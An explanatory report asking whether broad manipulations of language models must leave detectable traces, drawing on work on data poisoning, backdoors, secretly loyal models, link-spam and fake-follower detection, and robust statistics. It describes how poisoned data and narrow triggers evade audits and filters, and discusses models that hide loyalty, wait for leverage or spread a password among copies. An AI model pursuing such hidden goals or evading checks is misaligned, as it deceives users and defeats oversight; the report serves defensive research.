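# Must manipulations with broad behavioral effects leave broad detectable footprints?

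## The argument and its premises

Someone who secretly alters a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can alter it widely or narrowly. A wide change might make the model favor one company whenever a company could come up, from advice on laptops to help with a job application. A narrow change might affect answers only when a user types one rare phrase. The footprint argument, this report's name for reasoning that appears in several fields, is that the wide change is much harder to hide. Shifting so many behaviors would require altering a great deal of whatever produces them, and an alteration that large would be detectable.

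If the argument is right, the manipulations with the broadest effects are also the ones defenders are most likely to catch. But the argument is hard to state precisely, because "large" can refer to the effect, the change that causes it, or the trace that change leaves. Whether a manipulation is detectable also depends on who is looking and what they can see.

### What there is to manipulate

A language model takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The stored numbers are called parameters, or weights, which Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes as adjusting how a model prioritizes different aspects of its input. During training, the model processes an enormous collection of text, the training data, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model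 would have predicted that text slightly better. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, which developers use, among other things, to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they change from one question to the next while the weights stay the same.

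*Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides the places where an attacker can interfere into training, the model itself, its inputs and its outputs. Data poisoning acts on training. The attacker plants or alters training examples, and the model learns from them through the ordinary training procedure. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as the rare phrase above, and poisoning is a common way to plant one. Activation steering happens after training. Whoever runs the model adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its activations at some stage of the calculation, which changes its answers without changing its weights. Developers and researchers also use all of these techniques openly. A technique becomes a manipulation when someone uses it deliberately to alter the system's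 behavior and does not disclose it.

### Three premises and a corollary

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Changing many behaviors of a system requires changing much of the structure that produces them.
2. A wide structural change differs from what ordinary training or ordinary users produce.
3. A defender with realistic access can observe the difference.

It follows that broad manipulations are detectable. People often care more about the corollary, which is that any manipulation that stays hidden is narrow and can therefore do only limited harm.

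No single text is the canonical statement of this argument. Researchers in different fields hold different parts of it, with different degrees of confidence. The fraud version is probably the most solid. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) examines people who sell fake followers and fake reviews. It starts from the observation that these sellers "must add many edges", where an edge is one link from an account to something it follows or reviews. Christos Faloutsos, who advised the student team, put this in everyday terms in WESA's *CMU-developed algorithm detects fake Twitter accounts, Yelp reviews*: "It's near impossible to have 1,000 people follow exactly the same hundred targets." Premise 1 is close to arithmetic here, because a seller who promises 1,000 followers to each of a hundred customers has to produce 100,000 follows, however clever the method.

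With language models, the first premise is much less certain. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to arguing for it step by step. The essay is about secretly loyal models, which covertly advance the interests of a person, company or state (the principal). A simple backdoor only has to link a pattern to an output, and 250 malicious documents can be enough. A loyalty has to carry over to situations the attacker didn't foresee, so it likely takes more data. That data has to contain information about the principal, so it may be easier to detect. A model that keeps evaluating whether to help its principal must do so even when it decides not to act, which may leave traces inside it.

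One commenter strongly disagreed with the first of these steps, arguing that a large model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a covert sympathizer would behave. The commenter thought a short instruction would be enough to make the model act as one, without any training. The essay's author conceded that the model has this knowledge, but maintained that getting it to actually pursue a principal's interests through poisoned training data alone should still be harder than getting it to tie a phrase to an output. The author acknowledged that how much harder is an open empirical question.

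How much a manipulator must change depends on how much of the desired behavior the system already contains, and whether Premise 1 holds seems to depend on this. A social network contains no dormant fake follows that someone could switch on. A language model, however, has learned from the writing of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees, and the commenter bets that very little training would bring out the desired behavior.

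Premise 2 depends a good deal on how the model was changed. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, points out that editing the weights directly leaves obvious signs. Setting many weights to zero leaves the zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's prediction error jump compared with versions saved during training. Poisoned data acts through normal training and, according to the report, can bias a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Honest fine-tuning can also change many weights slightly, so a broad change is not suspicious in itself, and the defender needs some pattern that honest changes lack. For data poisoning, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for that pattern in the collective influence that a small poison set needs in order to work, but it describes the resulting separation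 from clean data as a prediction, not a guarantee.

In one version of the argument, width helps the attacker. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can plant passages among those documents. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) reason that if one planted passage out of ten decides the answer, the model must have relied on it more than on the other nine. They estimate this reliance from attention weights, which measure how strongly each word of the answer draws on each word of the input. A filter based on these estimates gave up to about 20 percent higher accuracy than earlier defenses, though attacks the researchers designed to evade it still succeeded up to 35 percent of the time. The filter can detect a planted passage because a small part of the material has a large share of the influence on the answer. This signal fades as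 the planted share grows. Once a majority of the passages are bad, Choudhary and colleagues note, no method can guarantee robustness without some outside source of truth. A wide enough change therefore no longer stands out from the rest of the material, which is a difficulty for premise 2 as it stands.

Banerjee and Aarne also offer a shorter argument for the conclusion, which doesn't depend on how much of the model the attacker altered. They rank systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because the bias shows up consistently and evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly, while a backdoor can lie dormant through the same tests. This argument is probably the better one for a model that favors a company in every answer, but it doesn't apply to a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. Even consistent bias can be hard to attribute to an attacker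 because, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, people disagree about what neutral would look like. An evaluator could measure a model's lean quite precisely and still be unable to say whether anybody put it there.

### Three things that can be broad

Part of the difficulty is that "broad" can refer to at least three different quantities. Expressed breadth is the share of ordinary inputs on which the manipulated system behaves differently from a clean one. Latent breadth is the share of inputs on which the manipulator could change the behavior by supplying a trigger. Structural breadth is how much of the underlying material the manipulator altered, whether training examples, parameters, directions in activation space, accounts or links. A footprint is any measurable difference between the manipulated system, or its data, and a clean one.

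A manipulation's expressed breadth can differ from its latent breadth. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, describes a password that removes all of a model's safety guardrails. Ordinary users never type the password, so expressed breadth is about zero, but latent breadth is close to total because someone who has the password can attach it to nearly any request.

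Expressed breadth can also be large when the planted material is narrow. The standard example is emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong essay, describes the original case, in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure computer code that contained nothing about values, and the models went on to endorse violence and assert that AIs should enslave humans. Fine-tuning on narrow data may still change many weights, though, and "structure" in premise 1 could refer to either the data or the weight changes.

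The fake followers show the reverse, since a thousand accounts and 100,000 links directly change only a hundred follower counts. This is consistent with premise 1, which says only that broad effects need wide changes, not that wide changes must have broad effects. The insecure code might seriously undermine the premise, at least if the structure in question is the training data.

### Two axes for secret loyalties

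Work on secret loyalties has its own way of measuring breadth. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, propose a research agenda and a map with two axes, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes in a line each. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a context that the model itself assesses continuously. Action space breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever actions the model selects by its own judgment. The map also has room for manipulations that involve no loyalty in any rich sense, and four examples roughly fill its corners:

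| | One kind of action, fixed in advance | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | A rare phrase sets off one harmful output | A password makes the model pursue a hidden goal |
| Any context | The model favors one company in every answer | The model pursues a hidden goal all the time, without a password |

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides an experimental case near the top left of the map. Lamerton and Roger built models that push users toward extreme actions in favor of one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behave as standard assistants. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats the outer edges of the map, where at least one of the two kinds of breadth is at its greatest, as the most concerning.

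Activation breadth can differ from expressed breadth, though the two coincide in the case of the favored company. A model with broad activation but narrow expression considers in every conversation whether to act for its principal, and may nearly always decide against it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the best strategy for such a model is to behave well for a long time and wait until it has real leverage. Its answers to ordinary questions could then match a clean model's word for word, and any footprint would have to be in the processing behind them. Clumsy training could still expose the loyalty. For example, an attacker who wants quiet sympathy for one dictator might get a model that noticeably supports authoritarian regimes in general. The essay acknowledges this possibility but finds little evidence so far that such spillover hinders attackers.

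The corollary moves from hidden to narrow and then from narrow to limited harm, but the three premises don't support the second step, and these cases count against it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage. This manipulation involves only one trigger and one action, but it could lose a battle. Forethought describes a scenario in which copies of a model that have seen a password pass it on to the other copies they work with, until most of the copies inside an AI company have it. The manipulation was narrow when the auditors tested it and became broad afterwards. The scenario concerns future systems that match human experts at AI research, and nobody has observed it. But the corollary is a general claim, so defending it requires some reason to think a narrow trigger would stay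 rare.

### What the defender can see

Premise 3 speaks of realistic access, which varies enormously. A defender may have:

- outputs only, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its answers (black-box testing);
- the weights, which also let them run the model themselves and inspect its activations (white-box analysis);
- the training data;
- a clean reference, meaning a model or dataset that they know to be unmanipulated and can compare with the suspect one.

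Having one item on the list does not guarantee having the others. Somebody who downloads an open model has every weight but typically none of the training data. A developer has both but can still lack a clean reference, because if the data was poisoned from the start of training, every saved version of the model has been exposed to the poison. The fraud investigators are unusually well placed, because a platform can see its entire network and use the many honest accounts as a rough reference.

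Forethought distinguishes three situations for AI companies. In Plan A, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the finished model from outside and inside, and prevents anyone from swapping the audited model for another. Plan B drops the record of the data. Plan C has only the audit, so an attacker may not need to poison the training data and can instead replace the audited model with a different one. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were in Plan C, and it expected even Plan B to prove insufficient in the end. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* is likewise relatively optimistic where defenders can inspect all the training data, and finds the picture "more challenging" where they can only audit the result.

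There are several substitutes for a clean reference, but none is very good. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since a single principal is unlikely to have tampered with them all. That should help, though models from different companies also disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering. The essay also suggests that defenders run the attacker's procedure themselves, study what it does to a model, and look for the same signature in other models. The author calls this a weak claim, and it does assume that defenders can guess the procedure.

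What an auditor knows matters as well as what they can access. An auditor who knows which politician to ask about has a far smaller job than one who knows only that something may be wrong. Partly for this reason, Lamerton and Roger tested their models against auditors at five levels. The list of possible principals might be short enough to manage. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training counts. Such a list helps against a loyalty that is always active, but much less against one triggered by a password, because the auditor can name the right principal and still never type the right phrase.

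### How strong a claim?

People use the footprint argument to make claims of very different strength. The strong version is that a broad manipulation is always detectable, whatever the manipulator does to conceal it, so a single well-made counterexample would refute it. Some work on data poisoning comes close to this version with the claim that effective poisoning guarantees detection.

The middle version is that a broad manipulation is detectable given a clean reference and enough samples. The number of samples needed depends on the size of the difference in each answer, which can be small even when the manipulation is broad. Suppose a clean model recommends the favored company in 20 percent of the answers where a recommendation would be natural, and the manipulated model does so in 40 percent. With about 80 answers from each model, the defender will detect the difference four times out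 of five, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the manipulator settles for 22 percent, the defender needs about 6,500 answers from each, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Anyone who can question both models freely can still collect that many. Without the clean model, the defender can't tell whether a rate of 22 percent is due to manipulation or to the quality of the company's laptops. For the rare phrase, asking more ordinary questions does not help, because the two models don't differ on those questions.

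The weak version is only that breadth raises the chance of detection, other things being equal. This is much easier to believe, but it establishes little about any particular model. It might still be useful for deterrence. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes the aim of defense as making an attack difficult enough, and the consequences of getting caught serious enough, that a rational attacker does not try. The defender does not need certainty for that. A substantial risk of exposure that grows with the attacker's ambitions would help deter an attack, provided that the attacker believes the risk is real and cannot get the same result with a password.

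## Spam and fraud: where wide influence has given itself away

Search engines and social networks have used the footprint argument against spammers for more than twenty years, usually without naming it. Spammers try to influence what very large numbers of people see, using links, accounts and reviews that the platform can record. Spam detection therefore has a long record of real attackers adapting to real detectors, which research on language models mostly lacks.

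### How a link farm works

PageRank, the method that made Google's search results successful, scores a web page by how often an imaginary reader would arrive at it. About 85 percent of the time, the reader follows a random link on the current page, and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page scores well if many pages link to it, especially pages with high scores.

Spammers can exploit the random jumps. Because the reader can land anywhere, even a page that nobody links to gets a small score of 0.15/N, where N is the number of pages on the web. A link farm collects these scores by creating M pages whose only link points to a target. Each page passes on 85 percent of its score, so the target ends up with roughly (0.15/N) × (1 + 0.85M). With 1,000 farm pages, the target scores about 851 times as much as a page with no incoming links. Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López derived this in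 a paper for Davison's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005). Premise 1 clearly holds for such a farm, since doubling the boost takes twice as many pages.

Effect and footprint are less closely related when existing sites link to one another to raise all their scores. Baeza-Yates and colleagues simulated this with 242 reputable sites in a graph of 310,486 Spanish ones. On a ranking scale from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top), the 242 sites' average position was 0.77. It rose to 0.99 when every site linked to every other, but adding only 5 percent of those links, about a dozen per site, raised it to 0.985. The broad effect still required extra links, but far fewer than the most conspicuous version of the scheme would use.

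### Two ways to recognize a farm

SpamRank, which Benczúr, Csalogány and colleagues presented at the same workshop, examines the pages that contribute to a page's PageRank score, called its supporters. Across the web, pages that already have many links tend to attract more, so a few pages have very high PageRank and a great many have almost none, a pattern called a power law. Benczúr and colleagues reasoned that an honest page's supporters should show the same pattern on a smaller scale, because many unconnected people created the links. A spammer has a limited budget and little reason to reproduce the parts of this pattern that don't raise the target's score. A spam page's supporters may therefore all have very low scores, or scores within a suspiciously narrow range.

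To find supporters, the program simulates 1,000 random walks from every page and records where they end. For each page with at least 1,000 supporters, it sorts the supporters into PageRank bands whose limits are spaced by a constant factor. Under a power law, the logarithm of the number of pages per band follows a straight line. If the line fits poorly, with a correlation below 0.85, the program penalizes the supporters. The penalties then spread along links as PageRank does and accumulate on the pages those supporters promote.

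Benczúr and colleagues tried this on 31 million pages from the German part of the web. When they drew 100 pages from the top five of twenty SpamRank bands, many were spam, but more than half were not. Most of the non-spam pages came from forums, online shops and archives whose software generates links from templates. Benczúr and colleagues thought it fair to flag these pages because they had set out to measure undeserved rank, whatever the intention behind it. But this is a problem for premise 2 of the footprint argument, because honest people also make wide, regular changes, and the test can't distinguish them from spammers. Human judges also had trouble. When they independently classified the same pages, their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

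A spammer can also imitate the honest pattern. Benczúr and colleagues acknowledged that a complete replica of the web would pass any automatic test based on links alone. Spammers are unlikely to build one, but a link farm that matches just the statistic SpamRank measures would take much less work and would still pass SpamRank. For this reason, they recommended combining many features, probably including some that don't depend on links.

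Spam mass, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2006, instead uses a list of trusted sites as a clean reference. The search engine calculates PageRank twice. The ordinary calculation gives a page's score, p. The second calculation, in which random jumps land only on trusted sites, gives p′, an estimate of how much of that score trusted sites account for. The difference, p − p′, is the page's estimated spam mass. If a page has a score of 10 and trusted sites account for 1, 90 percent of its rank comes from elsewhere. A replica of the web would fail this test, however natural it looked, if no trusted site linked to it.

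The quality of the list then matters a great deal. An honest site in a language or industry that the compilers neglected may look like spam, and checking candidates takes work. Benczúr and colleagues report that for TrustRank, an earlier method from the same research group, people picked 180 trusted sites by hand from 1,250 candidates. Spammers can also place links on trustworthy pages. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel, in the same workshop volume, considered link farms fairly easy to identify but comment spam harder, because spammers who post links under other people's blog entries benefit from those blogs' standing. Zhou and Pei (2009), in *Link spam target detection using page farms*, later examined the pages that supply most of a target's score and reported fewer false alarms and misses than SpamRank or spam mass.

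### Accounts that act in lockstep

On Facebook, the equivalent of a link is a Like, a user's endorsement of an organization's Page. Each account can Like a Page only once, so a seller of Likes needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to obtain, so the seller uses the same ones for many customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook built to detect this reuse. It searches for groups of at least n accounts that have all Liked the same m Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a short time window. A more tolerant version also counts accounts that match on most of the Pages. Each Page has its own window, so the accounts still match if the seller serves its customers at different times of the year.

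Beutel and colleagues illustrate the rule with limits of 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week, which are not the limits Facebook uses. Suppose a seller with 1,000 accounts has promised 1,000 Likes to each of 100 customers and tries to fill the orders immediately, one after another. The first four customers can get all 1,000 Likes. On each later Page, a twentieth Like would complete the forbidden pattern, so the other 96 customers get 19 each. The seller delivers 5,824 of the 100,000 Likes. Each Page can still gain up to 19 more per week, or nearly 1,000 in a year, so the rule mainly limits how fast a group can act. That probably ruins a seller who promises quick delivery, but it might not stop a government willing to wait.

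It is also unclear how much a cleverer seller could achieve. In 1951 Kazimierz Zarankiewicz asked how many links a network can contain without a complete block of n by m, and mathematicians have not solved the problem in general. At realistic sizes, the best general upper limit that Beutel and colleagues cite can exceed the total number of possible links, which makes it useless to the defender. They find it somewhat reassuring that spammers don't know the best strategy either.

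Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters that the system had flagged in February 2013 and found deceit behind all of them. Fake accounts explained only five. Malicious browser extensions explained thirteen, and the rest involved other malware, stolen passwords or tricks played on users. Many of the accounts therefore belonged to real people, and the system detected them by their joint behavior, where examining them one at a time might have revealed little. The 22 clusters don't show how many attacks the system missed, but tests with planted attacks give some idea. A single run had difficulty finding attacks that only just met the definition, with 50 accounts and 25 Pages, but caught nearly all the accounts in much larger ones. This is good evidence for the weak version of the argument, that breadth raises the chance of detection.

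Spectral methods can also miss small groups. These methods, which are related to the covariance-based tests for poisoned data, summarize a network by a limited number of its strongest patterns. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014) analyzed them from an attacker's perspective in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*. As Hooi and colleagues describe the result, a small enough attack will always escape detection because it contributes too little to appear among those patterns.

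### How much fraud can stay hidden?

FRAUDAR, the method of Hooi and colleagues, limits how much fraud it can miss. It also handles camouflage, the links that fake accounts add to popular singers or well-liked products to look normal. Its basic score for a group of accounts and products is the number of links inside the group divided by the number of members. Camouflage links lead outside the group, so they don't lower its score. Dividing by the number of possible links instead would give a single account with a single review the maximum score.

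There are far too many groups to check each one, so FRAUDAR starts with the entire network and repeatedly removes the account or product with the fewest remaining links until nothing is left. It then returns the highest-scoring group it had at any step.

This procedure can miss the best group, but its result always scores at least half as much. Suppose the best possible score is g links per member. Every member of the best group then has at least g links inside it, because removing a member with fewer would raise the score. Just before the algorithm removes its first member of that group, that member still has at least g links. The algorithm removes whoever has the fewest links, so everyone else remaining also has at least g. Since each link has two ends, the remaining group contains at least g/2 links per member.

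No group in the network can therefore score more than twice what FRAUDAR returns. Suppose the group it returns is honest and its members average 10 links each. Its score is 5, because each link joins two members, so no hidden group can score above 10. A scheme with 1,000 fake accounts and 1,000 products has 2,000 members and can contain at most 20,000 links. The table applies the same limit to other schemes.

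| Fake accounts | Products | Most links that could stay hidden | Share of possible links | Links per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 20% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11,000 | 11% | 110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

A fraudster can therefore have some undetected influence, which grows with the number of accounts they buy. Ten times as many accounts and products allow ten times as many hidden links, even though the larger scheme has to be much sparser. With 1,000 accounts, the fraudster can either give a thousand products a slight boost or give ten products all the fake reviews the accounts can write. The guarantee doesn't limit the second scheme at all. So the bound supports a fairly specific version of the footprint argument, that a fraudster can't give strong support to many products at once and stay undetected. These are worst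 cases, and FRAUDAR may well find groups with fewer links.

The full version gives less weight to links that point to popular products, because honest products can be popular too. This makes the limits stricter, but it assumes that each customer gets a substantial share of its links from the fraudsters. On a set of TripAdvisor reviews, Hooi and colleagues calculated that 50 fake accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 products would have to stay below a density of 2 percent to be sure of escaping detection. The limits depend mainly on the densest groups already in a network, so they are looser where honest users form tight clusters.

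FRAUDAR also found a very wide manipulation that nobody had dealt with. In a copy of Twitter's network from July 2009, with 41.7 million users, it picked out 4,031 accounts that had made 68 percent of all possible follows to a group of 4,313 accounts, or nearly 12 million follows. In a random sample of these followers, Hooi and colleagues judged 57 percent to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12 percent of randomly chosen other users. Many of the accounts had openly advertised services that sell followers, and their tweets were still online seven years later, even though Twitter had the network data all along. A large footprint makes detection possible, but somebody still has to look for it with a suitable method.

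### Limiting the damage without finding anyone

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes an algorithm for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. The algorithm limits each rater's influence according to their reputation instead of trying to identify fake accounts. Every rater starts with very little reputation, so they can shift a prediction only slightly. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether each rater's contribution made the prediction better or worse, and adjusts their reputation to match. A fake account can gain influence only by giving useful ratings first, and it loses that influence as it misleads people.

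The drawback is that the system ignores much of what honest newcomers know. If n shills each start with reputation r, their unearned influence is at most nr, so a designer who expects more shills has to make r smaller, and honest raters then need longer to earn full influence. IGERT, a US training program for graduate researchers, summarizes a later proof by Resnick and Sami that any recommender robust against n shills must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater. Preparing for a million shills instead of a thousand doubles this loss, because the logarithm doubles. That tradeoff seems reasonable, since the attacker needs a thousand times as many accounts.

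This defense works even if every shill remains hidden, so it doesn't depend on premise 3. It requires a later rating that shows who was right. Recommenders get one whenever a user tries the product, but a platform worried about political persuasion usually has nothing comparable.

### Websites for chatbots and accounts run by AI

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In February 2024 the French government agency Viginum described 193 of its sites. A year later the nonprofit American Sunlight Project estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read them. The nonprofit suggested that the network might be intended partly to get its articles into the text collected for language models, so that chatbots would repeat the material.

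This case fits the footprint argument very well on detection, since the network published millions of similar articles and investigators found them. Its effect is much less clear. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5 percent of answers and references to the network's sites in 8 percent. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims that the network had spread, which probably explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that reliable sources had covered little. If they are right, the campaign has had a fairly narrow effect despite being very wide and visible. Finding the websites also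 doesn't show whether a particular model learned from them. Once a company knows about the sites, it can remove them from a chatbot's search results, but it would have to test the model itself to find out what remains from training.

AI-run accounts are a more direct problem for the detectors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that language models could operate large numbers of accounts that have lasting identities, write original posts and adapt to the communities they join. Older networks of fake accounts often copied the same text or posted at the same moment because a simple program ran them all. The accounts in a swarm could do different work toward the same goal. This weakens SpamRank's assumption that reproducing the irregularity of honest behavior takes an attacker too much effort, because a language model produces varied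 behavior with little effort.

How much this matters depends on what the swarm is for. FRAUDAR uses only data on who links to whom, not wording or timing. If a customer has paid for 1,000 followers, the swarm still has to supply 1,000 follows, and accounts that serve many customers will still overlap, however different their personalities. A swarm meant to change opinions about a war or an election doesn't need any shared target. Its accounts can reply to different people in different places, and they may have nothing in common except a point of view that many honest users share. CopyCatch and FRAUDAR would then have no dense block to find. The warning is still mostly a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for statistically unlikely coordination, so they assume that some trace will remain. The platform might find that trace in how the accounts were created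 or which computers they connect from, but such evidence of common ownership need not grow with the breadth of the swarm's influence.

The argument works as well as it does for purchased followers because the influence being sold is a count of links, and the platform can see every link. Poisoning a language model's training data takes no fixed number of documents. One document may change the model's behavior far more than another, and the developer can't see the difference in a table of links.

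## When a large effect must show in the data

Statisticians have proved that one simple kind of effect, a shift in an average, must leave a visible trace in the training data if it is large, however cleverly the manipulator chooses the documents. Averages matter in training because each update to a model's weights combines adjustments computed from many separate examples.

### Moving an average

Suppose a developer scores each document in a dataset for how favorably it describes a company, and the clean scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). A manipulator replaces a fraction ε of the documents with poisoned ones, whose scores have a mean of d and the same variance. The mean of the whole dataset then moves by Δ = εd, and its variance increases by ε(1 − ε)d², which equals (1 − ε)Δ²/ε. For a given Δ, a manipulator who uses fewer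 documents therefore needs a larger d and increases the variance more.

| Shift in the mean | Added variance, 0.1% poison | Added variance, 1% poison | Added variance, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 249.75 | 24.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With 1 percent poison, a shift of 0.5 raises the variance from 1 to almost 26, which is easy to detect. A shift of 0.05 adds about 0.25, which is detectable with a thousand documents. A shift of 0.01 adds only 0.01. In a sample of 10,000 clean documents, the measured variance typically differs from the true one by about 0.014, so this increase can't be distinguished from sampling noise. A million documents would reduce the noise to 0.0014, but the developer would then have to know the correct variance to within 1 percent, which is rarely the case for real datasets.

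For the same shift, the trace gets fainter as the share of poisoned documents grows. A manipulator who alters a tenth of the documents slightly is much harder to detect than one who alters a thousandth of them drastically. The same difficulty arose for premise 2 of the footprint argument, in the case of planted passages.

### Many features at once

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that checking examples one at a time works badly when data have many features, as real data do. With 10,000 independent features of variance 1, an ordinary example lies about 100 units from the mean, because the small deviations add up. If 1 percent of the examples are poisoned and all lie 100 units away in the same direction, they move the mean by one unit, although none is unusually far out. Poisoned examples scattered in random directions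 would be just as hard to recognize but would largely cancel out, so the defender can safely leave them in.

Poisoned examples that all pull the mean in the same direction raise the variance in that direction. The defender looks for the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is about what clean data would produce, the defender can trust the mean. If it is much larger, the defender removes or downweights the examples farthest out in that direction and repeats the check. This also affects some clean examples, but Diakonikolas and Kane show how to make sure that it affects more poisoned ones.

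This procedure is backed by a certificate that the defender can calculate from the suspect data. The certificate assumes that the clean data are stable, meaning that when any fraction ε of the clean examples is removed, the rest still have a mean within δ of the true mean and a variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. If the variance of the suspect data is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the mean has moved by at most a constant times δ + √(ελ). *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) calls this the basic fact from which many robust methods start.

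The defender can reduce λ by filtering, but no test can get below the limit set by δ. If the defender knows only that the clean variance is at most 1, δ is roughly √ε, or 0.1 with 1 percent poison. For example, suppose 99 percent of the examples in a dataset sit at 0 and 1 percent sit at 10. The variance is 0.99, so the dataset could be entirely clean, with a mean of 0.1. It could also be a clean dataset with a mean of 0 to which someone has added 1 percent poison. The data are the same either way, so no test can tell which it is. When clean data follow a bell curve, extreme examples are much rarer and the limit falls to around 0.02, but it never reaches zero, even with unlimited data.

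The defender also needs a lot of data. In 10,000 clean examples with 1,000 independent features, the most variable direction will have a measured variance of about 1.7 by chance alone, which could easily hide an increase of 0.25. For data with thin tails, the number of examples the guarantee requires is on the order of the number of features divided by ε². With 1,000 features and 1 percent poison, that is ten million, up to a constant factor.

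This proves the middle version of the footprint argument for averages. A defender can detect a large shift if they have enough samples and know how much clean data should vary.

### Backdoors that stand apart

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the same mathematics that protects averages to find backdoors in image classifiers, even though a backdoor hardly affects a model's ordinary behavior. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images. The poisoned images carried a small mark and a wrong label, and networks trained on them put most marked images in the wrong class. The networks classified unmarked images as accurately as clean networks did, at 92 to 93 percent.

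To find the poisoned images, Tran and colleagues first train a network on the suspect data. For each class, they record the network's late-stage activations for every image and subtract the class average. They find the direction in which these activations vary most and score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Then they discard the highest-scoring images, removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images they expect, and train a new network on the rest.

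The method is guaranteed to work if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the share of poison within the class. Some threshold then separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of each on the wrong side. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7 standard deviations apart at 10 percent poison and about 24.5 at 1 percent. In the earlier calculation, this means the poison has to add nearly six times the clean variance.

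Before filtering, the reported backdoors with 250 poisoned images succeeded on 74 to almost 100 percent of marked test images. The filter usually removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it missed 57, but the network trained on the filtered data misclassified only 2 percent of marked images, compared with 1.2 percent for a network trained on clean data.

The same calculation failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels. Clean photographs of birds already differ so much from one another that a small mark adds very little variation. A network amplifies the mark during training because the mark alone is a strong indicator of the label. The defender relies on this amplification, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will happen. It proves only that poison can be separated if its representation differs enough from that of clean data. Attackers who know about the test can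 try to keep the representations similar, and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) cites earlier work in which they succeeded.

The separation can also be missing when the planted data contain no explicit trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on three code-writing models. Even when 20 percent of the data was poisoned, the best score was 0.34, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms. Other statistics may do better. *GradSentry* (2026) examines the weight adjustment that each fine-tuning example would produce near a language model's output. In all the models it examined, the adjustments for poisoned examples were spread more evenly over many directions than those for clean examples. But the backdoors it studied directly alter the output, and the result may not carry over to a gradual bias.

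### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim that any effective poisoning of a dataset is guaranteed to be detectable, which is close to the strong version of the footprint argument. They put no limit on the attacker's ingenuity or computing power, so the claim depends heavily on what "effective" means.

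The proof uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. For each possible label, the method scores how odd the image would look with that label, and it scores the examples in a dataset the same way, using their own labels. The label's p-value is roughly the share of examples that look at least as odd. The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above a threshold r. If a new image comes from the same source as the dataset, its prediction set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − r.

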